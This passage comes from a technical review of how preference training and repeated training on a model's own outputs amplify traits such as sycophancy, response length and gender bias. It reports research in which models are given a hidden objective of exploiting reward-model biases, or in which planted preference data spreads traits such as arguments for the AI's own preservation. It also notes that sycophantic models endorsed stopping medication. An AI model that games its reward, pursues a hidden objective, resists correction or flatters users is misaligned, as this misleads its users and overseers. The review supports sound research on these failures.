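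Some developers now publish a copy of their model after every stage of training, which allows a more direct test. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage for three such models, SmolLM3, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3. One test measured how often a model dropped a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user pushed back. Preference training lowered this rate in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 but raised it in OLMo 3 by 3.3 percentage points, from about 60%.

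On the opinion questions from Perez and colleagues, most of the increase in sycophancy in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 came before preference training. Preference training then caused no change in SmolLM3 and added 7.2 points in Tülu 3, mainly on philosophical topics. In OLMo 3, training on example answers added 8.0 points, and DPO, a form of preference training, added only 2.2. The largest increase, 11.7 points, came from a later stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method in which a program typically checks whether answers are correct. Preference training was therefore not necessary for sycophancy to increase in these models, and most of the increase came from other stages.

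*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reached a different conclusion about one of the same models. It found that sycophancy emerged in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 during DPO. When the researchers instead trained the pre-DPO model only to imitate the preferred responses from the same data, sycophancy increased less than half as much. Six other methods that learn from the contrast between a better and a worse response all produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO.

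The two papers measure sycophancy differently, which may explain some of their disagreement. Neither paper cleanly tests whether human preferences cause sycophancy, because the preference data for these open models relied heavily on responses or judgements from other language models.

The second paper also found that sycophancy was hard to trace to particular examples. The researchers removed up to 60,000 of the comparisons that seemed most responsible, and sycophancy barely fell, although the same technique worked well for other behaviours. Selecting the most sycophantic comparisons from this kind of data didn't make models much more sycophantic either, though it did with an older, more general preference dataset. If many apparently neutral comparisons each contribute a little, inspecting or filtering individual examples between rounds would do little to stop sycophancy from growing.

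Developers can instead penalise agreement in the reward, which worked when Papadatos and Freedman tested it on feedback about poems. The linear correction that Fein and colleagues tried was much less successful. The choice of task may explain the difference. A poem has no correct rating, so the poem test could not show whether the penalty also suppressed justified agreement. Shapira and colleagues think that reducing sycophancy is the easy part if developers have a reliable detector, and that the harder question is whether they can do it without losing the other benefits of preference training.

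Penalties on other traits could also affect sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit users who described a personal conflict and whom other users judged to be at fault. Responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. A length penalty might therefore favour sycophantic responses, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the training runs that used one.

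### A keyword that accompanies better answers

Sycophancy is hard to isolate because agreement is often correct and labellers may like it. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) avoided this problem by planting a trait nobody wanted, frequent use of the word "AI". They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to give two kinds of answer. One was accurate and safe but kept mentioning AI, while the other never mentioned it but was unhelpful and told the user to do something harmful. The model mixed the two mainly when a prompt contained "can you", and otherwise usually gave an answer that didn't mention AI.

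The experimenters sampled four responses to each of 5,120 prompts and had GPT-4.1 rank them for helpfulness and harmlessness. The best and worst responses to each prompt became a training pair. In 41.2% of pairs, only the preferred response used the keyword, and in 0.1% only the rejected one did. GPT-4.1 did not favour the keyword itself, since it chose the response without it 79% of the time when two responses had similar content. Twenty human judges, who picked the best and worst responses for 1,000 prompts, produced a similar imbalance of 36.1% to 1.3%.

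Training on these labels made the model use the keyword in almost every response. The table gives the share of responses that used it in the main experiment and several variations.

| Experiment | Optimisation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | PPO or DPO | 19% | nearly 100% |
| Main experiment | Best-of-16 | 20% | 60% |
| No trigger phrase | Best-of-16 | 45.4% | 97.2% |
| Answers with the keyword only slightly better | Best-of-16 | 11.0% | 33.2% |
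| Answers with and without it equally good | Best-of-16 | – | no increase |
| Qwen3-4B without the planted link | PPO | 10.0% | 21.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B without the planted link | PPO | 11.0% | 15.0% |

The control with equally good answers shows that the keyword spread because it accompanied better answers. Once quality no longer depended on the keyword, slightly more pairs had it only in the rejected response than only in the preferred one, and optimisation stopped spreading it. The researchers also tried nine more worrying traits, including sexist propaganda, promotion of Coca-Cola and arguments for the AI's own preservation. All nine became more common under best-of-N when they accompanied better answers.

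Best-of-N selected the keyword even when the reward model was not biased towards it. Hahm and colleagues repeated best-of-N with four public reward models that had never seen the planted data. All four gave lower scores to responses with the keyword than to otherwise similar responses without it. Skywork-Llama-8B, for example, gave average scores of 3.2 with the keyword and 7.7 without. But among the policy's own responses, it gave −6.3 to those with the keyword and −37.4 to those without. Best-of-N therefore selected responses with the keyword because the others were much worse.

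The reward model trained on the planted labels did acquire a bias towards the keyword. On pairs with similar content, it scored the version with the keyword 0.6 points higher on average. Among the policy's own responses, those with the keyword scored about 8.5 points higher. The two sets of responses are too different for an exact comparison, but most of the larger gap must reflect differences in quality. An audit based on matched pairs would have found a modest bias and greatly underestimated how strongly optimisation favoured the keyword, because that depends on the reward gap among the responses the policy actually produces.

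The clean models in the last two rows of the table separate these effects. They had no special tendency to put the keyword in better answers, so any increase must have come from a reward model trained on the planted labels. The increase was much smaller, from 10.0% to 21.4% in one model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. If these figures come from 500 responses each, as in the main evaluation, the second increase is only about two standard errors. The "after" figures come from the checkpoint with the best overall quality, where a developer might well have stopped, not the end of training.

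When Hahm and colleagues mixed planted pairs into ordinary human preference data, a 5% share was enough to increase keyword use under best-of-N about as much as the original dataset did. At 3%, the effect did not appear. The two answers in an ordinary pair probably seldom differed in their use of the word "AI", so the planted pairs supplied most of the reward model's evidence about it. The same could happen with any rare word or phrase that happens to appear in a good batch of answers.

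They also tested three kinds of reward model designed to resist such errors. With one that averages the parameters of several reward models, the keyword still appeared in 100% of answers under PPO. The other two held it to 59% and 67%, but the policy improved much less: its answers beat the starting model's 64% and 70% of the time, compared with more than 90% for the averaged reward model. This trade-off follows from the design, since the policy had hardly any good answers without the keyword to learn from.

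These experiments show that optimisation can spread a trait that labellers don't want if it accompanies something they do want. Hahm and colleagues leave open how often this happens in ordinary training. The answers without the keyword were harmful by design, and few real traits separate good answers from bad ones so cleanly.

Even the control with "slightly better" answers had a large bias. Among its pairs where only one response used the keyword, that response was preferred 97% of the time. Pairing the best of four responses with the worst had removed most of the close comparisons. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen with a 55:45 preference.

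The rise from 19% to nearly 100% also took place within one optimisation, on labels collected once, so it is not evidence of growth from round to round. When the researchers repeated the process with new labels, the later rounds had different results.

### Rewarding some biases and testing for others

All the planted traits described so far either earned reward or accompanied something that did. Another experiment tested whether training on some biases could increase others that earned no reward. Anthropic had earlier built a model with the hidden objective of exploiting reward model biases, and challenged teams of researchers to uncover that objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt this model from Llama 3.3 70B and released it publicly.

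The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents that described about 50 supposed biases of reward models. According to these documents, for instance, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and to answers about sport that ask for the user's favourite team. The researchers then sampled several responses to each prompt from the model, sometimes instructing it to exploit the biases. An automated classifier counted the biases each response exploited, and this count was the reward. They then used DPO to train the model on pairs that set the two highest-scoring responses against the two lowest.

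The researchers tried to keep five biases out of this second stage by filtering out examples where one of them applied. They then tested the model on those five and on five of the rewarded ones, with 100 prompts for each. DPO made the model exploit both groups more. The model began to show traits that had earned no reward, apparently because it had learned from the documents that they belonged with the rewarded ones. The exact solution for the optimised policy applies to one prompt at a time, so it doesn't cover this kind of spillover from one set of prompts to another.

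When Sheshadri and colleagues instead trained the model only to copy the high-scoring responses, it exploited the rewarded biases more and the other five less than before. They suspect that their filter missed some examples where one of the five biases applied but the response did not exploit it. A model that copies such examples learns to leave the bias out. DPO does not teach this when both responses leave the bias out, because it trains the model on the difference between them.

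The experiment is weak evidence of how often this would happen by accident. Its reward was a count of exploited biases rather than a score learned from preferences, and the model had already been trained on descriptions of the traits reward models were supposed to like. The nearest natural equivalent would be a model that had learned about real reward model biases from research papers and discussions on the web. When the researchers described a new bias only in the prompt, this Llama model was only slightly more likely to exploit it if they attributed it to a reward model than if they attributed it to another source, such as an academic reviewer.

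## Response length across rounds of preference training

Length is the easiest trait to track from round to round because a program can count it, so several papers report how long a model's answers were after each round of preference training. The best-known papers date from 2024 and used models that are now old. Newer work shows that length does not always grow.

### Where the preference for length comes from

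Human labellers prefer longer answers only slightly. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) reports response lengths in two preference datasets. In HH-RLHF, the chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. In a dataset of Reddit post summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. These differences of 5% and 8% are small compared with the variation in length, which has a standard deviation of about 74 tokens in HH-RLHF.

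Language models used as judges also favour longer answers, and they now supply many of the labels. Park and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 compared answers from various 13-billion-parameter models with those from an older OpenAI model. The models' win rates had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of different tokens in their answers, although better models may also have included more information.

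Longer answers can also earn credit for real content. When a grader uses a checklist, an answer that covers more ground usually satisfies more items. In one such experiment, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Length was strongly correlated with the number of items satisfied among those that required something to be present, but not among those that required something to be absent. The paper also notes that longer answers make more claims, each of which could be wrong.

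*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes an experiment in which Singhal and colleagues used a reward based only on response length. Training with this reward reproduced most of the improvement that ordinary RLHF had made over training on example answers.

### How DPO goes beyond the lengths in its data

Park and colleagues used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on each of the two collections. The trained models' answers were on average about twice as long as those in the data, and many were longer than almost any answer in it. Smaller values of τ produced longer answers.

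The formula for weak optimisation suggests that a small length difference in the data can make responses much longer. It predicts that average length will rise by Cov(length, r)/τ. If preferences are weak and both responses in each pair come from the reference policy, the covariance is roughly how much longer chosen responses are than rejected ones, on average. That difference is 3.9 tokens in HH-RLHF, so the predicted rise is about 8 tokens at τ = 0.5, 39 at τ = 0.1 and 78 at τ = 0.05, which would double the length of a typical answer in one round.

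Park and colleagues emphasise another cause. They used DPO's formula to recover the reward implicit in each trained policy and compared it with answer length. The two had little or no correlation on the original comparisons, but length accounted for 30 to 46% of the variation in reward on the policies' own, longer answers.

Answers also lengthened quickly, almost doubling within the first tenth of a pass through the data in one run on HH-RLHF. The model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point. Further training only made the answers longer and moved the model further from its reference policy.

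### Comparing models at equal length

Longer answers are sometimes better, so growth in length alone is not evidence of a bias. A common way to separate length from quality is the *length-controlled win rate* of AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 prompts in which GPT-4 Turbo judges whether a model's answer is better than a reference answer. Dubois and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the prompt and the difference in length, then set that difference to zero. The result estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the reference answers.

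*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* reports that adjusting win rates for length raised the benchmark's agreement with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. If a model's raw win rate is well above its length-controlled one, some of its apparent quality comes from length. But the length-controlled rate is a statistical estimate, made without shortening any answers, and it may remove credit for extra content that readers would find useful.

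### What happened over two or three rounds

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used Llama 2 70B as both the policy and the judge. After initial training on human-written examples, the model produced four answers to each new prompt and scored them out of five. The researchers trained it with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, then repeated the process with the new model in both roles. The scoring instructions gave points for covering more of the question, which probably favoured longer answers.

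Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, trained OpenChat-3.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, for three rounds against a fixed reward model. They ran the training once without a length penalty and once with a penalty from the second round onwards. The table gives average lengths and win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Experiment | Rounds of preference training | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
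|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding, no penalty | 0 | 1,092 | 9.9% | – |
| | 1 | 1,552 | 15.4% | – |
| | 2 | 2,552 | 20.4% | – |
| OpenChat, penalty from round 2 | 0 | 1,376 | 12.4% | 17.7% |
| | 1 | 2,058 | 30.5% | 29.4% |
| | 2 | 1,938 | 41.7% | 42.1% |
| | 3 | 2,045 | 50.3% | 50.5% |
| OpenChat, no penalty | 3 | about 5,600 | 57.6% | 45.5% |

The self-rewarding model's answers grew by 42% in the first round and 64% in the second. The second round used more training pairs (6,942, against 3,964), so the larger increase may not mean that growth was accelerating. The answers probably also improved. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, the researchers preferred each successive model over a baseline by a larger margin, although human judges can favour length too. As a judge of other answers, the model also agreed with human rankings slightly more often, on 81.7% of pairs, up from 78.7%. A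 judge can therefore improve on a standard test while the answers it rewards keep getting longer.

Without a penalty, OpenChat's answers reached almost three times the length of GPT-4's and contained a lot of repetition. Its length-controlled win rate was still far above the 29.6% from a single round of DPO, so the extra rounds improved the answers as well as padding them. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user queries, however, the model's score fell from 22.1% after one round to 18.1% after three.

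The reward model never changed and each round used the latest model as the reference policy, so accumulated optimisation pressure could explain this growth. Unlike the share of responses with a yes-or-no trait, length has no natural maximum, so answers can keep growing until they reach a limit the developers set.

The labelling method in such experiments may add to the growth in length, because each label records only which response scored higher, not by how much. If two responses differ only in length, human labellers with a slight preference for longer responses might choose the longer one 55% of the time, while a reward model that scores longer responses slightly higher will favour it every time.

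*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes DICE, a method that starts from a model already trained with DPO and uses its implicit reward to pick the best and worst of 16 answers to each prompt. Without a correction for length, the answers picked as best were on average 1,031 characters longer than those picked as worst. One round of training on such pairs raised the raw win rate of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 10.7% to 15.4%. The length-controlled win rate rose only from 12.7% to 13.3%, so most of the apparent gain came from length.

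Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *AIPO* that answers lengthened more over several rounds of training than in one. The repeated rounds also involved more training steps, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of repetition. After a single round, a Mistral model's answers averaged 1,623 characters when it was trained on existing answers and 2,198 when it was trained on its own.

Shen and colleagues hypothesize that responses grow longer partly because a model's own answers are so similar. The two answers in a pair had an average similarity of 0.86, compared with 0.64 for pairs from the existing dataset. In their view, such similar answers are hard for the reward model to rank, but DPO still trains the model to favour one over the other. Shen and colleagues also found that stronger starting models generally had less trouble with length.

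Features other than length also drift. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for four rounds and used GPT-4o to infer which features, such as clarity or vividness, the model favoured. With two existing methods, the mix of features moved steadily further from its starting point.

In all of these experiments, models labelled the new responses. No person could reject padded answers between rounds, so the results may overstate how much length would grow with fresh human labels.

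### Adding a length term

To correct for length, Park and colleagues subtract α|y| from the reward, where |y| is the length of the response in tokens and α sets the strength of the penalty. The optimal policy becomes

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp([r(x, y) − α|y|] / τ)

Solving this for r and substituting it into the Bradley–Terry formula, as in ordinary DPO, gives the loss

−ln σ( τ ln[π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − τ ln[π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)] + α(|y⁺| − |y⁻|) )

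Only the last term is new. If the chosen response is longer, this term accounts for part of the labeller's choice, so the policy learns less from the pair. With α = 0.01, the pair's weight at the start of training falls from 0.50 to 0.27 if the chosen response is 100 tokens longer, and rises to 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter. At this α, 20 extra tokens cancel a 55:45 preference.

Developers could also shorten answers by raising τ, but that weakens everything else the policy learns from the labels. Park and colleagues found that policies with a low τ and a length penalty wrote answers about as long as policies with τ = 0.5 and no penalty, but their win rates were higher by almost 20% on HH-RLHF and 15% on the summaries. Much of the useful learning therefore did not depend on longer answers.

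Liu and colleagues used the same loss over several rounds, with α = 0.02, and the average length stayed near 2,000 characters. But a correction designed for one round may not work over several. SimPO, a variant of DPO that divides a response's log-probability by its length, still led to much longer answers than the other methods when Shen and colleagues ran it for repeated rounds.

Developers can apply the length penalty to the reward, as Lamparth and colleagues did, or use it only to select training pairs. Chen, Liu and colleagues took the second approach. When ranking the 16 answers, they subtracted α from each answer's score for every character, and searched for the α that made winning and losing answers equally long on average. With α = 0.023, the average difference in length fell from 1,031 characters to −21. They then trained with the ordinary DPO loss, so they did not need a series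 of training runs to find a good penalty.

DICE also recalculates α in every round. If α stayed fixed while the reference policy changed, a small error in it would accumulate just as the original bias did. Even with recalculation, some lengthening may have returned in the second round, when a Llama 3 model's raw win rate rose by 5.2 points but its length-controlled win rate rose by only 2.5.

### How a correction can overshoot

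An overly strong penalty makes answers too short. The table shows results for Zephyr after one round of DICE with different penalties, using only newly generated pairs.

| Penalty | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,570 | 15.4% | 13.3% |
| α = 0.023 | 2,109 | 19.3% | 18.9% |
| α = 0.046 | 876 | 9.1% | 14.4% |

Doubling the penalty cut the answers to less than half the length and lowered the raw win rate below that of the original model. The length-controlled rate also fell, so the answers had lost useful content as well as padding. Balancing the pairs gave the best of these three results, but it is not always the right target. If the better answers to a set of prompts need to be longer, equal average lengths would mean the penalty is too strong.

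Overshoot can be harder to see when a correction uses an average over many prompts. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published method that adjusts reward scores according to length. Across all the AlpacaEval answers, it cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer reward models gave shorter ones higher scores after the correction, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original bias. Optimisation compares answers to the same prompt, so the second measurement is the relevant one. The result resembles the bias against padded answers that Fein and colleagues found in newer reward models.

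### Newer training methods

Many developers now use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and trains the policy towards those that score above the group's average. The policy generates new responses at every step, so training may have no separate rounds, and any increase in response length under a fixed reward happens within a single optimisation run.

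*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of training with older methods that work in rounds. All runs started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After three rounds of one older method, answers averaged 1,969 characters with a Bradley–Terry reward model and 3,249 with a model that compares responses along several dimensions. Both versions had length-controlled win rates of about 40%.

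The paper's own method used the second of these reward models, but put every dimension on the same scale and reduced the weight of any dimension that began to dominate. The resulting model's answers averaged 1,600 characters, and its length-controlled win rate was 56.5%. The same reward model can therefore lead to very different lengths, depending on how training uses it. Responses in this method's training could not exceed 512 tokens, or around 2,000 characters, which may also have kept the model's answers short.

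Answers still grew substantially in other recent experiments. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained models on professional questions in law and finance, with several language models as graders. Answers grew from about 1,900 tokens in law and 2,400 in finance to about 4,900 with every grader. The runs had no effective KL penalty. The paper does not determine how much of the additional text was useful. In another run, answers fell from 808 tokens to about one.

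The training algorithm can favour length even if the reward does not. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) cites a finding that GRPO artificially lengthens responses, especially incorrect ones. The original version of GRPO averages the loss over the tokens in each response, so a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one.

Adding a length penalty to GRPO brings a different problem. When every answer to a question is wrong, the task reward is the same for all of them and only the penalty separates them. GRPO then rescales the scores within the group, so even a tiny penalty becomes a full-strength signal in favour of the shortest wrong answer. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, avoid this by multiplying the reward by a length factor:

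adjusted reward = R / (1 + α · length / average length in the group)

A wrong answer with R = 0 gains nothing from being short. On the MATH500 mathematics problems, ordinary GRPO reached 87.2% accuracy with 5,788 tokens per answer, and the multiplied version reached 88.7% with 2,405. One competing penalty cut answers to 1,265 tokens but lowered accuracy to 60.5%. Li and colleagues also report shorter answers at a similar reward in preference training. Their analysis assumes rewards between 0 and 1, but many reward models give negative scores. The formula multiplies a longer answer's score by a smaller factor, which brings a negative score closer to zero and would therefore favour longer answers.

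Training can make reasoning models' responses shorter or longer. *Beyond Markovian* (2025) trained three models on mathematics and found that responses mostly became shorter, because the models initially made many redundant checks of their own work. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), a model's responses became much shorter when it trained on one dataset but longer when the researchers added a second. Measuring only total length can also miss opposite changes within a response. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) found that solutions developed fewer but longer steps over several rounds of self-rewarding training on mathematics.

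## Training models repeatedly on their own output

In the length experiments, a reward model or a judge chose the answers that the next model learned from. Suppose instead that developers train each new model on the previous model's outputs without ranking or filtering them. If 10% of the first model's outputs have some trait and each new model imitates the previous one perfectly, the share will stay at 10% in every round.

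In practice, each model learns from a limited sample of the previous model's outputs, so a trait's share drifts randomly. With 30 outputs per round, the share of a 10% trait typically moves by about 5 percentage points in a round. With 50,000 outputs, it moves by about 0.1. Rises and falls balance out on average, but a trait that drops to zero can't return, because the next model's training data contains no examples of it. If drift is the only force, the trait eventually disappears in 90% of chains and appears in every output in the other 10%. This loss of rare features is the simplest form of *model collapse*, the decline in variety and quality among models that learn from earlier models' outputs. Without a reward, a trait grows reliably only if the copying favours it.

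### Iterated learning

Researchers who study the evolution of language use the term *iterated learning* for a process in which each learner in a chain learns from data that the previous learner produced. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analysed chains of learners who all begin with the same *prior*, the probability they give to each possible language before hearing any of it. Each learner hears some utterances, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, chooses a language and speaks it to the next learner.

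If each learner picks a language at random, in proportion to the updated probabilities, the chain converges to the prior. Neither the starting language nor the amount of data passed between learners changes this result. For a language model that restarts from the same base model each round, the prior corresponds roughly to the base model's habits. An implanted trait should then fade to the base model's default level, while a habit the base model already has should persist but not exceed its original strength.

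The outcome changes if learners always choose the most probable language. Suppose their prior is 55% for language A and 45% for language B, and each utterance has a 10% chance of sounding like the other language. A learner who hears two conflicting utterances picks A, because the prior favours it. A speaker of B is then followed by a speaker of A 19% of the time, while the reverse happens only 1% of the time. By a formula in the paper, the long-run share of A is 0.19/(0.19 + 0.01), or 95%. But with one or three utterances per learner, there are no ties for the prior to break, and A's long-run share is 50%. A slight preference can therefore become almost universal or disappear, depending on how much data each learner gets.

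Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) apply this second version to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*. They prove that if every generation shares a prior and picks the most probable hypothesis, the chain eventually concentrates on a single peak of the prior. Filtering the data between generations can rule out some peaks.

Most of their experiments used in-context learning, in which a model reads earlier outputs in its prompt and its weights stay the same. In one, models invented acronyms in batches of 20, with the previous batch as examples. Language models tend to prefer common words. When 2 of the 20 starting acronyms were common words, the share of common words rose from 10% to 44% on average, and when 10 were, it rose from 50% to 96%. Passing on only acronyms that were not common words kept the final share between 22% and 50%. Only one experiment updated a model's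 weights. It studied response length and used another model to rank the responses, so it doesn't test what happens when a model copies its outputs without selection.

Ordinary fine-tuning aims to reproduce the frequencies in the data, so it is closer to the learners who choose at random than to those who choose the most probable option. But developers often generate text at a *temperature* below 1, which makes likely words even more likely. At a temperature of 0.8, a habit that depends on a single choice and has a 60% share rises to 62% after one round of perfect copying and to 98% after ten. A habit that starts at 40% falls to 2% over the same ten rounds. A routine sampling setting can therefore make majority habits grow and suppress minority ones, even without a reward.

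### Evidence that biases grow

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models for ten generations on 50,000 passages each. They restarted from the same base model every time and sampled at a temperature of 0.8. Word forms became more regular and rare variants disappeared first, as iterated learning predicts.

The researchers also scored how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar grammatical structures. Without a filter, this score rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. They sustained the score only by keeping the most useful 70% of passages, as judged by a larger model on tasks such as question answering. Keeping a random 70% did not sustain it. The experiment supports the idea that copying amplifies a learner's biases, but the researchers measured grammar, not behaviour such as flattery.

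Social bias is closer to the behaviours this report covers. In *Bias Amplification* (Wang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-2, a small 2019 model, leaned further to the political right with each round of training on its own text. The drift continued even when the researchers prevented model collapse.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tracked a gender gap in a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They first trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies, divided equally among 28 professions, and then for five rounds on biographies it wrote itself. In the *seeded* version, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography, so about half of the text was still human-written. In the *few-shot* version, it wrote whole biographies from a prompt containing three real ones.

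The researchers measured the gap by asking each model to choose between a person's actual profession and a related one, such as nurse or physician. They compared accuracy for men and women within each profession and combined the differences into one figure, their root mean square in percentage points. As a control, they kept training a model on the human biographies.

| Further rounds | Human text | Seeded, continuing from latest model | Seeded, restarting | Few-shot, continuing from latest model | Few-shot, restarting |
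|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 15.4 | 17.4 | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 15.9 | 14.2 | 15.6 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 20.4 | 18.3 | 13.9 | 19.7 |
| 5 | – | 19.4 | 17.9 | 13.5 | 18.9 |

The gap widened in all four versions that used the model's own text, and stayed between 11 and 13 in the control. When seeded training continued from the latest model, the disadvantage grew from 9 points to 43 for male nurses and from 21 to 49 for female attorneys, though nobody had rewarded either.

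The gender gap also widened before general ability fell. After one seeded round, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was almost unchanged at 42.0%. It later dropped to 32.1%, but the control also fell, from 42.1% to 34.6%. Most of the decline therefore seems to come from repeated training on a narrow set of biographies, whoever wrote them. The wider gender gap, however, is specific to training on the model's own text.

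The evidence that the gap kept growing from round to round is weaker. In the seeded version with restarts, nearly all the increase came in the first round. In the few-shot version that continued from the latest model, the gap peaked in the second round and then returned almost to its starting value, while accuracy at naming professions fell from 80% to 72%. The paper reports no margins of error, and figures for single professions vary widely. For fashion models, the difference went from 7 points in men's favour to 21 in women's, then to 24 in men's.

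Convergence to the base model's habits doesn't explain the result either, since the gap was only 10.3 before any training on biographies. Sampling at a temperature of 0.9 may have exaggerated the most likely associations, but the researchers did not test whether the gap would still widen at 1.

### Evidence that traits hold steady or fade

The broadest test of behavioural traits found little growth. An operation is *idempotent* if repeating it has no further effect, and Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, conclude that this describes most training on a model's own outputs. They implanted seven traits:

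- sycophancy
- superstitious optimism
- a mystical, effusive tone the paper calls "bliss"
- hopelessness
- cynicism about human nature
- pessimism about the chip company NVIDIA
- a tendency to give harmful advice

Each chain began with a model fine-tuned on examples of one trait, often only a few dozen. That model answered new prompts, mostly personal dilemmas, and its answers became the training data for the next model. GPT-4o-mini used a scale of 1 to 100 to score every model's answers to 12 test questions per trait. The researchers counted a trait as growing if its score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above that of the chain's first model.

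In **supervised fine-tuning**, each new model learns to imitate the previous model's answers, normally starting again from the original model. The experiments used Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.3-70B, with as few as 30 answers per round. Traits rarely grew, and their growth was sensitive to small changes in the setup. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples and each later one on 30 or 40. With 26 initial examples, it dropped almost to zero by the sixth round. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, the mystical tone neither grew nor faded much, and in some chains it lasted for 20 rounds.

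Growth was also rare when models wrote free-form documents instead of answers, appearing in only 12 of 270 runs. This setup roughly imitates web text entering a later model's pretraining.

Roe and colleagues then repeated some of the fine-tuning runs in which a trait had grown, changing only the random seed. With the same implanted model, growth recurred in 43 of 170 attempts, made up of 36 of 60 for hopelessness and 7 of 110 for all the other traits together. When they also retrained the implanted model, growth recurred in only 1 of 170. This makes growth look more fragile than it is, because many of the retrained models never acquired the trait and so had nothing to amplify. Small differences in training mattered a great deal. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 examples could raise the implanted model's score from about 5 to 40.

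As a behaviour grew stronger, the model usually became less coherent. Optimistic models ended up writing strings of lucky emojis, and hopeless ones ended up repeating apologies. A developer would notice this quickly. Sycophancy was a partial exception. Sycophantic models fell into stock phrases of praise but remained fluent while they endorsed dangerous plans, such as stopping medication.

The results changed when the researchers used DPO, training on pairs in which the preferred answer came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original model. They tested four traits on Qwen3-4B, with 40 to 160 pairs per round and τ between 0.025 and 0.4. When each round continued from the latest model, optimism and the mystical tone grew reliably across a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme. Cynicism grew moderately, and harmful advice hardly increased. Answers scored as fairly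 coherent in most runs, although their sentences became very short.

When each round restarted from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a much larger set of pairs, and its score stopped rising after the second round. Continuing from the latest model does not cause growth by itself, since the researchers found no growth when they did this with free-form documents and plain imitation.

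DPO in this experiment involves selection, unlike training that simply copies a model's outputs. The labels always favour the newer model, so training reinforces anything that sets it apart from the original. Each round adds to the last, much as in the earlier calculation with a moving reference policy. The researchers meant the labels to represent users who consistently prefer recent models, but they acknowledge that real users might stop preferring a trait once it became extreme.

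### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the different kinds of trait studied. Roe and colleagues implanted unusual personalities that the original models rarely showed, and iterated learning predicts that such traits fade. The Qwen model had already learned links between gender and profession in pretraining, so copying favoured them.

The chains also differ in how much data they pass on. One that passes on 30 answers per round is subject to much more random drift than one that passes on 27,752 biographies. This could explain why the smallest fine-tuning runs showed isolated cases of growth while the larger ones stayed steady.

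Differences in measurement may partly explain the conflicting results. The gender gap widened by about 6 points, which would not have counted as growth on the 100-point trait scale, where the threshold was 15 points. The two scales are not comparable, but a test with that threshold and only 12 questions could easily miss a slow, steady increase. However, the studies that found growing social bias used much smaller models, and nobody has shown that the effect also occurs in large ones.

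Neither set of experiments approaches the scale of real pretraining. Both show that continuing to train from the latest model can make biases grow more. This happened with DPO, and the largest gender gap also came from a model trained without restarts.

### What selection changes

People rarely publish or reuse everything a model produces. Someone who asks an image generator for a picture typically gets four versions and keeps one, and only that one may end up in a later training set. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse this kind of copying. In their model, a user sees K outputs and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the output's reward. The next model learns only from the chosen outputs. As K becomes large, the new model approaches

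p_(t+1)(y) = p_t(y) · exp(r(y)) / (average of exp(r) under p_t)

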